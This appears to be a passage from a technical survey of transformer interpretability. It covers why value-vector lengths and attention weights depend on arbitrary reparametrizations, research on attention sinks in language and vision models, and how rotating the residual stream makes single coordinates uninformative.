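| Input word | average | 68.5 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 59.9 |
| Input word | best | 29.8 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 26.3 |

Weighted lengths did better in every comparison. Their best result with four heads, 25.0, falls between the scores of fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0), two programs written specifically for word alignment.

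Part of the advantage may come from how the test treats the token that ends each sentence. The models often gave this token a large weight but a short vector. Kobayashi and colleagues let both methods select it and counted that choice as "no alignment", whereas earlier studies had probably excluded it. A method based on weights would select it more often and so miss real alignments. Excluding the token might have narrowed the gap, but Kobayashi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

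They also tried to find a good layer without the human alignments, by choosing the one with the largest average weighted length. In the four-head model, the layer chosen for input words had an error rate of 25.0 per cent, as good as the best layer. The layer chosen for output words had an error rate of 83.0 per cent, far worse than the average layer. A large weighted length therefore does not by itself show that a layer aligns words in the intended way.

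### Raw lengths and the output matrix

Kobayashi and colleagues measured value vectors after the output matrix, while Bricken and Pehlevan measured them before it. The raw lengths before the output matrix are arbitrary. To see this, multiply W_V and b_V by a positive number c and divide W_O by c:

(c vₛ)(W_O / c) = vₛ W_O

Every raw value vector in the head becomes c times as long, but the projected vectors and the model's outputs stay the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that this rescaling works with any method of encoding positions. In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), all heads in such a group must use the same factor c.

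If the two vectors in Bricken and Pehlevan's example belong to different heads, this rescaling can reverse which weighted vector is longer. Dividing the first head's value matrix and bias by 20 and multiplying its output matrix by 20 shortens its value vector from 20 to 1 without changing the function the model computes. The vector's weighted raw length falls from 2.0 to 0.1, while the other's stays at 1.0. Since the GPT-2 plots pool all heads and layers, some of the length differences they show may reflect only the scales of different heads.

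Scaling all of a head's value vectors by a common factor cannot change which one is longest, but a more general change can. For any invertible matrix G, we can replace W_V by W_V G, b_V by b_V G and W_O by G⁻¹ W_O without changing the head's output. Suppose a head has the value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and its output matrix is the identity. If G divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10, the raw value vectors become (0.2, 0) and (0, 10). The second vector was half as long as the first and is now 50 times as long. The new output matrix reverses the change, so the projected vectors are still (2, 0) and (0, 1). *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_V W_O can be identified from a head's output, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) reaches the same result.

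Bricken and Pehlevan recommend scaling all value vectors to length 1 before interpreting attention weights. They trained a GPT-2 model that does this internally, and it performed almost identically to an ordinary one in training. But scaling the value vectors does not make the weights a measure of contribution, because the output matrix can still stretch unit vectors by different amounts. If it multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become vectors of length 10 and 0.1. With equal weights, the first token's contribution is then 100 times as long as the second's.

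If someone has recorded only raw value vectors, the projected lengths are easy to recover from

‖fₛ‖² = vₛ (W_O W_Oᵀ) vₛᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is small (64 by 64 in this version of BERT) and needs computing only once per head. Another solution is to choose the coordinates so that the two lengths agree. *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, from the TransformerLens software library for studying language models, describes a way to do this with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Putting the whole stretch into W_V leaves an output matrix that preserves lengths. The sizes of the stretches, called singular values, do not depend on G, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) includes them among a head's invariants. They measure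 how strongly a head can stretch its inputs, which limits the length of a projected vector, but not how much a particular token contributes.

### Shifting every value vector

Projected lengths survive all these changes, but they depend on an arbitrary zero point. Because attention weights sum to 1, adding the same vector b to every value vector adds exactly b to their weighted average:

Σₛ aₜₛ (vₛ + b) = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ + b

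The output matrix turns the extra term into b W_O, which doesn't depend on the text or the attention weights. BERT adds an output bias b_O to the summed outputs of all the heads in a layer. Subtracting b W_O from b_O restores the original output, so the shift is a reparametrization of any model that has both biases.

Two papers contain parts of this argument. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) derives that a value bias passes through attention unchanged, and *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to every value shifts the output by that vector.

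The shift can change which token contributes more without changing the output. Suppose the value vectors have one coordinate, the output matrix is 1 and the output bias is 0. Two tokens have attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values 0.1 and 3. The output is 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, and the second token contributes the larger term. If we subtract 3 from both values and add 3 to the output bias, the values become −2.9 and 0, and the output is still −2.61 + 0 + 3 = 0.39. The first token now contributes the larger term, and the second contributes nothing.

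With more coordinates, one can rearrange many tokens at once. Write g for the shift b W_O. The squared length of a shifted vector is

‖fₛ + g‖² = ‖fₛ‖² + 2 fₛ · g + ‖g‖².

The last term is the same for every token. If the projected value vectors are linearly independent, we can choose g to give the products fₛ · g any values, and so put the lengths in any order. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so this works for up to 64 tokens in a head.

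Kobayashi and colleagues leave the output bias out of their analysis because a fixed vector is unrelated to the interaction between tokens. But the value bias also contributes a fixed vector, b_V W_O, which they include in the length of every token's fₛ. Moving this vector into the output bias would change those lengths without changing the model's output.

TransformerLens offers exactly this step. It sets the value biases to zero and replaces the output bias by

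b_O + Σ b_V W_O, summed over the heads of the layer.

According to the library's documentation, a value bias has a constant effect on the layer's output, regardless of which head the bias belongs to. For years the library converted the weights by default when it loaded a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that a new loader, introduced in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the conversion, and that the developers removed the old loader in September. Loading GPT-2 with the old default and with the new one can therefore give different projected lengths for the same head and the same text.

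### What the shift does to the BERT results

For each head of BERT, one could choose the shift so that the average value vector of ordinary words is zero. The length of the separator's vector would then equal its original distance from that average, which may be large. The claim that the separator contributes little could become false without any change in BERT's predictions. The correlations of −0.69 and 0.75 and the error rates for alignments based on length also depend on the zero point. The error rates for alignments based on weight do not, because the shift does not change the weights.

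Part of the finding about the separator still holds when the same shift is added to all of a head's vectors. If the head's separator vectors are all shorter than r, any two of them are less than 2r apart, and the shift does not change the distances between them. So when r is small, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the separator outputs nearly the same vector in every text. Defining an inactive head by this nearly constant output is also better than defining it by an output near zero, because a constant output carries no information about the text, whether or not the constant is zero.

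Comparing layers is also difficult because BERT applies LayerNorm to the sum of the residual stream and the attention update, which removes the sum's overall scale. We can double the residual stream entering one attention layer by doubling the scale and shift of the LayerNorm before it. If we also halve the layer's query, key and value matrices and double its output matrix and output bias, the sum doubles, and the next LayerNorm removes the factor of two almost exactly (implementations add a tiny constant before dividing). All projected lengths in that layer have then doubled, but the predictions are the same. Comparisons between layers should therefore at least divide each length by the size of the residual stream there. The standard translation transformer also applies LayerNorm this way, so the rule of choosing the layer with the largest average length depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

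LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so any part of a projected value vector that is equal in all coordinates adds to the vector's length but has no effect on the model. It is best to subtract this part before measuring the length.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, have neither a value bias nor an output bias, so the shift is not possible in them. A related problem can still arise if the projected value vectors of all tokens share a large common part, because that part reaches the output whatever the attention weights are and makes every token's contribution look large.

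### Moving weight from one token to another

The difference between two projected value vectors survives the rescaling, the change by G and the shift. It also has a direct meaning, because moving an amount δ of attention weight from token s to token r changes the head's output by

δ (fᵣ − fₛ).

In the example with values 0.1 and 3, moving 0.2 of attention weight from the first token to the second changes the output by 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58. The change is the same after the shift, when the values are −2.9 and 0.

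In a real head, the weights change because the attention scores change. Write y for the head's output Σₛ aₛ fₛ. Raising the score of token s by a small amount ε gives it more weight and takes weight from all the others in proportion. The output changes by approximately

ε aₛ (fₛ − y).

This formula includes both the attention weight and the projected value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues wanted, but it measures the vector from the head's current output instead of from zero. Adding the same vector to every fₛ also adds it to y, so the difference between them stays the same. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* uses this cancellation to prove that such a shift does not affect the gradients of the scores during training, provided the gradient arriving from later layers stays the same.

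One can also ask what happens if the head cannot attend to a token at all. Softmax then distributes that token's weight over the others in proportion to their own weights, and the output changes by

−aₛ (fₛ − y) / (1 − aₛ).

Removing the first token raises the output from 0.39 to 3, and removing the second lowers it to 0.1. By this measure the first token matters much more, although its weighted length in the original model is 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the second. The table compares the measures in three equivalent versions of the head. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the first token.

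| Quantity | Original | Values × 10, output matrix ÷ 10 | Values − 3, output bias + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.1 and 3 | 1 and 30 | −2.9 and 0 |
| Projected values | 0.1 and 3 | 0.1 and 3 | −2.9 and 0 |
| Weighted projected values | 0.09 and 0.30 | 0.09 and 0.30 | −2.61 and 0 |
| Difference between projected values | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Change in output if the token disappears | 2.61 and −0.29 | 2.61 and −0.29 | 2.61 and −0.29 |
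| Output including bias | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The weighted length measures how much the output would change if a zero vector replaced the token's value and all weights stayed the same. For a separator with a zero vector and a weight of 0.9, the output would not change. But if the separator were removed, the other tokens' weights would grow tenfold, and so would the head's output. A short vector therefore explains why the separator adds little to the output, but not why changing its weight would make no difference to BERT's predictions. Any weight the separator loses must go to other tokens, whose vectors may be long. The same applies to attention sinks in newer models, which are positions that receive much of the weight whatever their content.

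A head's attention weights can change completely without changing its output on a particular text. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 1, and so do the weights 0, 1 and 0, although the head attends to entirely different tokens. In BERT, every head has such alternative weights for any text of more than 65 tokens, provided all the weights are positive. There are then more weights than equations they must satisfy, since 64 equations fix the output and one fixes the sum of the weights. Brunner and colleagues proposed in 2020 to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention makes no difference for short texts and ignores the lengths of the vectors that do affect the output.

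A change in a head's output may also fail to affect the prediction, because later layers may not use it or other heads can compensate for it. To test whether a token matters to the prediction through a given head, one can block the head's attention to that token, run the rest of the model and compare the log-probabilities with the original ones. None of the reparametrizations above changes the result.

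## Attention sinks in recent language and vision models

In BERT, many heads put their spare attention on the separator. In most newer language models, they put it on the first token, which often receives more attention than all other tokens together. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token received 71 per cent of the attention weight in LLaMA-3.1-8B on educational web pages, averaged over heads, layers and positions. The first token is often just a marker for the start of the text, so the weight can hardly reflect its meaning, but the model may still use the vector at that position.

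Part of the answer follows from the architecture. In a model that generates text from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same marker, the first position has the same hidden state at every depth, and the same value vector in every head, whatever comes after it. This vector can't carry any information about the text. Only the weight on it varies, and the output of a head is

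o = a s + (1 − a) w

where a is the attention weight on the sink, s is the sink's projected value vector, and w is the average of the other projected value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. Raising a weakens the other tokens' part of the output and adds more of the fixed vector s. (If the text begins with an ordinary word instead, s depends on that word.) Researchers mostly agree about the weakening. They disagree about whether s matters.

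### The length of the sink's vector

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In all five models, the typical length of the sink's vector was between 5% and 30% of the median length in the same head.

They measured the vectors before the output matrix was applied, so the ratio depends partly on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the value vectors. The finding is still a good reason to look further, and the zeroing experiments below do not depend on these coordinates.

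A short vector can add more to the output than a long one if its attention weight is large enough. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which position supplied the longest weighted vector at each step. The sink did so more often than any other position in about 60 per cent of the heads of LLaMA-3.2-1B and 51 per cent of those of Gemma-7B. In at least half of the heads of the other three models, the most frequent position was neither the sink nor the current token.

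### Setting the first token's value to zero

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models need the sink's value vector. After a model had computed and stored its keys and values, they replaced the first token's value vector with zeros, either in all heads or only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 per cent of their attention on average. They then ran nine benchmarks, and the table gives the average score and three of the individual scores, in per cent. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, HellaSwag has short texts for which the model must choose the most sensible ending, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

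| Model | Heads with a zeroed value | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 75.4 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 50.3 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | high-sink heads | 75.5 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 79.1 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 74.7 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | high-sink heads | 79.1 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 67.1 |

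Zeroing the first token's value vector in all heads lowered the larger model's average score by one point, which Fu and colleagues can fairly call negligible, but the smaller model lost a third of its MMLU score. The results for the high-sink heads, which give the first token most of their attention, support their view much better, because zeroing the vector in only these heads made no difference to the scores. The damage came from the other heads, where the first token gets less attention and its value vector may be of ordinary size. However, the selective test also zeroed fewer vectors. Zeroing the vector in an equal number of low-sink heads would have shown whether the choice of heads or their number explains the contrast.

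Zeroing the value does not take away the attention weight. With s = 0 the output is (1 − a) w, so the other tokens stay as weak as they were. The experiment therefore leaves untouched what Fu and colleagues regard as the purpose of the sink, which is to act as a gate that turns a head up or down. The size of the gate is

1 − a = 1 / (1 + exp(z₀ − L))

where z₀ is the attention score of the sink and L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other tokens. Adding a constant to all the scores cancels in the difference z₀ − L, so the gate is well defined.

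Some developers now build the gate into the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, with no token or value vector attached to it. The attention weights on the real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shows how much the head's output is scaled down. Adding the same constant to the scores of all real tokens has no effect in ordinary attention, but here it changes the output because the learned number stays the same.

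### Contribution weights

Two vectors of equal length can add to each other or cancel, so Cunningham and Cirone propose a measure that includes direction. Write aⱼ for the attention weight on token j, fⱼ for its projected value vector and o for the output. The contribution weight is

cⱼ = (o · aⱼ fⱼ) / ‖o‖²

The formula projects the weighted vector aⱼ fⱼ onto the direction of the output and divides by the length of the output. Since the weighted vectors add up to o, their contribution weights add up to o · o / ‖o‖² = 1. The same number is also a product of three factors:

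cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖fⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, fⱼ)

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The contribution is negative when the vector points more than 90 degrees away from the output, because the cosine is then negative.

For example, suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and two other tokens 0.1 each. Their projected value vectors are (−0.5, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4). The weighted vectors are (−0.4, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.4), which sum to (0.2, 0.4). The contribution weights are −0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted vectors of the sink and the third token both have length 0.4, but the third token supplies most of the output and the sink reduces it. If we set the sink's vector to zero, the output becomes (0.6, 0.4), which extends 1.4 times as far in the direction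 of the original output.

Cunningham and Cirone mostly use a version for whole layers, in which o is the sum of the outputs of all heads and the contributions of all tokens in all heads add up to 1. By this measure, the first token's average share in LLaMA-3.1-8B falls from 0.708 to 0.142. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters it falls from 0.632 to 0.243. (They list a 3-billion-parameter model with exactly the same three averages as the 8-billion one, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

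Contribution weights use projected vectors, so they don't change under a rescaling or any other invertible change between the value and output matrices. Dividing by the length of the output also removes any overall scale. Like weighted lengths, though, they depend on the zero point in models with a value bias and an output bias. In the earlier example with values 0.1 and 3 and weights 0.9 and 0.1, the contribution weights are 0.23 and 0.77. After the shift by −3 they are 1 and 0, although the model computes the same function. The Llama models have neither bias. In any model, the measure becomes unstable when vectors nearly cancel. If two tokens add 3 and −2.9, the output is 0.1 and the contribution weights are 30 and −29.

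A contribution weight is by definition the product of attention weight, relative length and cosine. To see which factor matters most, Cunningham and Cirone fitted contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B with one or two factors at a time. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance, attention weight times relative length 58 per cent, and attention weight times cosine 83 per cent. For the first token, attention weight explained only 8 per cent, while relative length times cosine explained 73 per cent. Because the three factors define the contribution weight, these figures describe how the factors vary and can't show that contribution weights predict anything about the model's answers.

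### Removing tokens by rank

Cunningham and Cirone tested how removing tokens affects the predictions of Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K and a collection of web pages. In every head, they ranked the tokens by one of four measures, averaged over all later positions: attention weight, weighted length, weighted length divided by the length of the output, or the absolute value of the contribution weight. At each layer, they then set the projected value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p of the correct tokens. A good measure should rank tokens high if removing them raises perplexity a lot and low if removing them hardly changes it.

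On GSM8K, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models, and attention weights did worst. Adding the cosine improved the ranking more than adding the lengths had. The order was largely the same on web pages. On multiple-choice tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to drop.

The main test excludes sinks, defined as all tokens whose cosine similarity with the start marker exceeds 0.95. In an additional test that included them, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest contribution weights made them worse gradually. Attention weights therefore did better by the test's own rule, which is that a measure is good if removing its top tokens does the most harm. Cunningham and Cirone nevertheless count the result against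 attention weights, because these weights single out tokens without meaning. Sinks also mattered in Qwen3-8B, which has several. Most of the measures ranked them as unimportant, yet removing them early hurt the model. The tests are good evidence that contribution weights rank ordinary tokens better, but removing sinks did harm that their small contribution weights would not lead one to expect.

The intervention also favors contribution weights, because they exactly predict its immediate effect. Setting one token's vector to zero in a layer reduces the output, along its original direction, from 1 to 1 − cⱼ. The advantage of contribution weights might be smaller with another kind of removal, such as replacing the vector with an average one.

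### Idle store or opposing vector

Fu and colleagues treat s as practically zero, so a head can place attention it doesn't need on the sink with almost no effect. Cunningham and Cirone argue that the sink actively opposes other tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they found that the first token's projected value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' vectors had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2 between raw value vectors in their five models.

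The effect of such opposition depends on the sink's attention weight. Suppose w has length 1, s has length 0.2, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The component of s along w is then −0.04. At a sink weight of 0.5, the other tokens add 0.5 in the direction of w and the sink subtracts 0.02, or 4 per cent of that. At a weight of 0.9, they add 0.1 and the sink subtracts 0.036, which is more than a third. A sink with a short vector can therefore cancel a substantial part of the small output that a nearly inactive head would otherwise add.

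Cunningham and Cirone propose that the sink's function is to cancel drift. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens add up to this drift because the vectors share a common direction. To test whether s matters, they scaled it down in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as s shrank. This is evidence that s matters, but it doesn't show that its particular direction does. Later layers have adapted to receiving s, and shrinking any fixed vector they had adapted to could raise perplexity in the same way. A more specific test would remove only the component of s along w.

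Their other main argument concerns the length of a head's output. If the sink were only a store, they reason, the output should be shortest when the sink takes all the attention. They find the shortest outputs at weights clearly below 1. From the formula for o, the squared length is

‖o‖² = a² ‖s‖² + 2a(1 − a) (s · w) + (1 − a)² ‖w‖²

With the numbers above, the output is shortest at a = 0.93, where its length is 0.185, compared with 0.2 at a = 1. But if s is at a right angle to w, and so doesn't oppose it, the minimum is still below 1, at a = 0.96, with a length of 0.196. Cunningham and Cirone themselves derive that the minimum moves to a = 1 only if the cosine between s and w is at least the ratio of their lengths. Almost any sink whose vector isn't exactly zero should therefore have a minimum below 1.

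The first token's average contribution in LLaMA-3.1-8B is positive, at 0.142, so on average its vector adds to the layers' output. This doesn't rule out that it opposes the other tokens, because a sink can do so and still point along the output if its own weighted vector makes up much of that output.

"Idle store" is a good approximation for the heads that give the first token most of their attention, at least in the two Qwen3 models and for benchmark scores. It isn't exact, since perplexity can change even when multiple-choice answers don't. There is good evidence that the sink's vector points slightly away from the others, but it is still a hypothesis that training gave it this direction to cancel drift.

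### Sinks that broadcast

On a plot of attention weights, a sink appears as a vertical stripe, because nearly every position attends to the same token. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on two artificial tasks produce this stripe for opposite reasons. In one task, a single head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and copy all others. It learned to make the tokens with that feature attend to a sink whose value vector was close to zero. Fesser and colleagues call this a NOP, after the computer instruction that does nothing. In the other task, a model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. That token also became a sink, but its value vector was as long as any other, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position. They call this a broadcast.

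They also prove how short a NOP sink's vector has to be. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

‖s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

For example, if the attention weight on the sink is at least 0.95, the output's length is at most 0.1 and V = 1, then the sink's vector is at most 0.16 long. These lengths are measured after applying the output matrix.

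Fesser and colleagues tell the two kinds apart in trained models by measuring the sink's relative value length and the rank of the head's output. The rank is close to one if all positions receive multiples of the same vector. They found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. A second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the outputs of their heads had rank close to one.

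However, this classification is less reliable in vision transformers, because they usually have both a value bias and an output bias. If we add a long vector b to every value in a NOP head and subtract its projection from the output bias, the model's outputs don't change. But the sink now has a long value vector, and every position that attends to it receives nearly the same vector from the head, so the head meets both criteria for a broadcast. A better test is whether the sink's value vector changes from image to image. Adding b doesn't affect these changes, and only a vector that changes can carry information about a particular image.

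### Sinks in images

Models that answer questions about images cut each image into patches and turn each patch into one or more tokens. Developers often use the attention on these tokens to find the part of the image that an answer relies on. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on questions about small objects with known positions. The paper counted an image token as a sink if the token received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object that the question was about.

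Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. In four of them, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral families, every position can attend to all earlier ones. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in the same direction as the value vector of the sink in the text.

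Zhang and colleagues then removed these sinks without changing any value vector. They found that the keys of image sinks point in the same direction as the key of the text sink, so they moved each image sink's key along this direction to the median of the image keys. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most-attended image token never lay on the object before the change, but did so for 41 per cent of the images afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 73 per cent, and the first answer token's probabilities hardly changed (KL divergence of 0.003 nats). Most of the freed attention went back to the text sink. Anyone reading the original attention map would have concluded that the model did not use the object, although its accuracy was the same.

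Redirecting the freed attention to the image instead raised the attention on the object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still did not improve. The sinks do cause problems when the attention map is used for other purposes. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B zoom into the most-attended region partway through its reasoning, the region missed the object 78 per cent of the time with the original map and 10 per cent with the corrected one.

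In most of Gemma-4's layers, a position can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the text sink is usually out of reach. A few image tokens replace it and take 63 to 81 per cent of the attention within the image. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so attention maps that look alike in Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL have very different effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 makes real use of these tokens.

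The value vectors support that conclusion better than the removal test does. Editing the keys in that test changed Gemma-4-12B's output considerably, with a KL divergence of 0.53 nats, but the most-attended image token's share of attention fell only from 0.15 to 0.13. Since the sinks largely survived, the change in output doesn't measure what the model loses without them. The value vectors' ordinary length doesn't prove that they describe the picture either, because vectors of that length could be nearly the same for every image.

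### Detecting hallucinations from sink scores

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no support in the input. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) try to detect hallucinations from attention weights alone. Their method, SinkProbe, gives every token a sink score, which is roughly the average attention it receives from the tokens that follow. In each head it keeps only the few largest scores, without recording which tokens they belong to. A logistic regression then combines the scores from all heads and layers. It is trained on answers that another language model has labelled as true or false.

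Binkowski and colleagues tested the detector on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions, and report that it beat other attention-based detectors in the vast majority of cases. They also show that some of those detectors use nearly the same information as this one. One of them computes the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the attention weights. Because no token attends to later ones, the matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each entry equals a token's sink score minus its attention to itself.

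The classifier can be useful for one model even if nobody knows why it works, but we need to know why to decide when to trust it elsewhere. The largest score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, usually the start marker. From the third-largest score down, the scores belong increasingly to tokens in the answer, especially on mathematics problems. For tokens near the end of an answer, the average covers only a few positions, so a single large weight is enough to produce a high score. Some of the signal could therefore come from the answer's length or ending.

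Value norms are a possible explanation. Binkowski and colleagues argue that a sink can dominate the output at many positions if its value vector is long, but can have little effect on the output if the vector is short. In each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they compared the length of the attention output vector in hallucinated and correct answers, at the tokens that most influenced the classifier. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where the classifier's weights also peaked, though some layers did not fit this pattern. They infer that the classifier relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors, but say that this evidence does not establish a cause.

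The evidence is indirect, because the peaks could coincide even if no particular sink's vector is connected to the errors. The paper's formula for a head's output also leaves out the output matrix, so vector lengths from different heads are on arbitrary scales. One could test the idea by training the same classifier on contribution weights, or on attention weights times projected lengths. If the large values behind some sinks predict hallucinations, the new classifier should do better on held-out questions, and sinks with near-zero values should not improve its predictions.

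### What to put in place of a removed vector

Zeroing a value vector is meant to remove its contribution to a head's output. This works in models without value and output biases, where a zero vector adds nothing to the residual stream, but in models with both biases the position of zero is arbitrary. Zeroing the sink's value in the original version of the NOP head above would barely change the predictions. In the shifted version, it might change them a great deal, because it would remove the vector b that the output bias cancels.

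Even a zero that the architecture fixes may be an unusual input for the trained model. If the start marker supplies the same vector in every text, the later layers have always received some multiple of it. Removing it tests both whether those layers need it and how they respond to an input that never occurred in training. The problem grows when an experimenter zeroes many vectors in every layer at once, because each layer then also receives the altered outputs of earlier layers.

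In trained vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues replaced a sink's value vector with zeros, with another sink's value or with an ordinary token's value. In a separate test, they removed the attention to the sink. For NOP-like sinks, zeros and other sinks' values changed the final representations of the image very little, but an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Removing the attention, which forces a head to distribute its weight over tokens it would otherwise have ignored, also disrupted them. This suggests that the model depends heavily on having these sinks to attend to, even though it makes little use of their values.

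For broadcast-like sinks, removing the sink's contribution had a large effect, but replacing its value with another sink's did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's. Much of what such a sink sends out therefore seems to be common to sinks in general. Replacing a vector with one from the same head on another input also avoids the zero-point problem, because only the difference between the two vectors matters. The result then shows only whether the prediction depends on the sink supplying this vector rather than the other one.

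## Single coordinates of the residual stream

Software can record the residual stream one coordinate at a time, but a high value in coordinate 512, for example, does not by itself indicate a particular topic or state. This is because one can rotate the whole stream of a standard transformer without changing any of its outputs, and coordinate 512 then holds a mixture of all the old coordinates.

### Rotating everything that reads or writes

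Suppose the stream has two coordinates and a hidden state is h = (3, 4). A neuron reads it through the input vector u = (1, 2). Leaving out normalisation for the moment, the neuron receives h · u = 3 + 8 = 11. Now let R be the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). It turns the hidden state into

hR = (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8, −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) = (5, 0)

and the input vector into uR = (2.2, 0.4). The neuron still receives 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11. If some component then adds (0, 1) to the stream, the original state becomes (3, 5). In the rotated model the component has to add (0, 1)R = (0.8, 0.6), which gives (5.8, 0.6), and this is (3, 5)R. The two versions stay in step however many components follow. The first coordinate was 3 in one version and 5 in the other, and the second was 4 in one and 0 in the other.

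The recipe for a whole model follows from RRᵀ = I, the property that defines an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection):

- Multiply everything that writes to the stream by R on the right. This covers the embedding table, the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and their output biases.
- Multiply everything that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the left. This covers the query, key and value matrices, the MLP input matrices and the output head.

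A reading matrix W then receives hR and computes hR RᵀW = hW, as before. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that the model's outputs stay the same for any orthogonal R, provided the model uses RMSNorm without learned scales. Queries, keys, value vectors and neuron activations are also unchanged. The neurons' axes are separate from those of the residual stream, and the neurons' nonlinearity fixes them.

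### What normalisation permits

RMSNorm divides a hidden state by a number that depends only on the state's length. It divides (3, 4) and (5, 0) by the same number because both have length 5, so applying the rotation before or after RMSNorm gives the same result.

A general invertible matrix fails here. Suppose it multiplies the first coordinate by 10. The states (3, 4) and (4, −3), both of length 5, become (30, 4) and (40, −3), with lengths of about 30.3 and 40.1. RMSNorm now divides them by different numbers. The next matrix can undo the factor of 10, but no fixed matrix can undo a factor that changes from state to state. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) makes the same restriction in its proofs, allowing any invertible matrix for a model without normalisation but only orthogonal ones for a model with it.

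This restriction is why lengths and angles keep a meaning in the residual stream when they have none among queries. For any two hidden states h and k,

(hR) · (kR) = h R Rᵀ kᵀ = h · k

so every dot product survives, and with it every length and every angle.

The learned scales of a normalisation layer, called gains, depend on the axes, but one can multiply them all into the matrices that follow and then set the gains to 1. Applying gains and then a matrix is equivalent to applying a single matrix. For example, with gains of (2, 1), a neuron that reads through (1, 2) computes the same thing as a neuron without gains that reads through (2, 2).

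LayerNorm needs one more step, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Without its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1) and (5, 0) into (1, −1). If it commuted with the rotation, the second result would be (−1, 1)R = (0.2, 1.4). Subtracting the mean earlier solves this. If the embedding table and every component write only vectors whose coordinates average zero, the stream always has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract. The learned shift goes into the biases of the next layer. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and the model's outputs stay the same.

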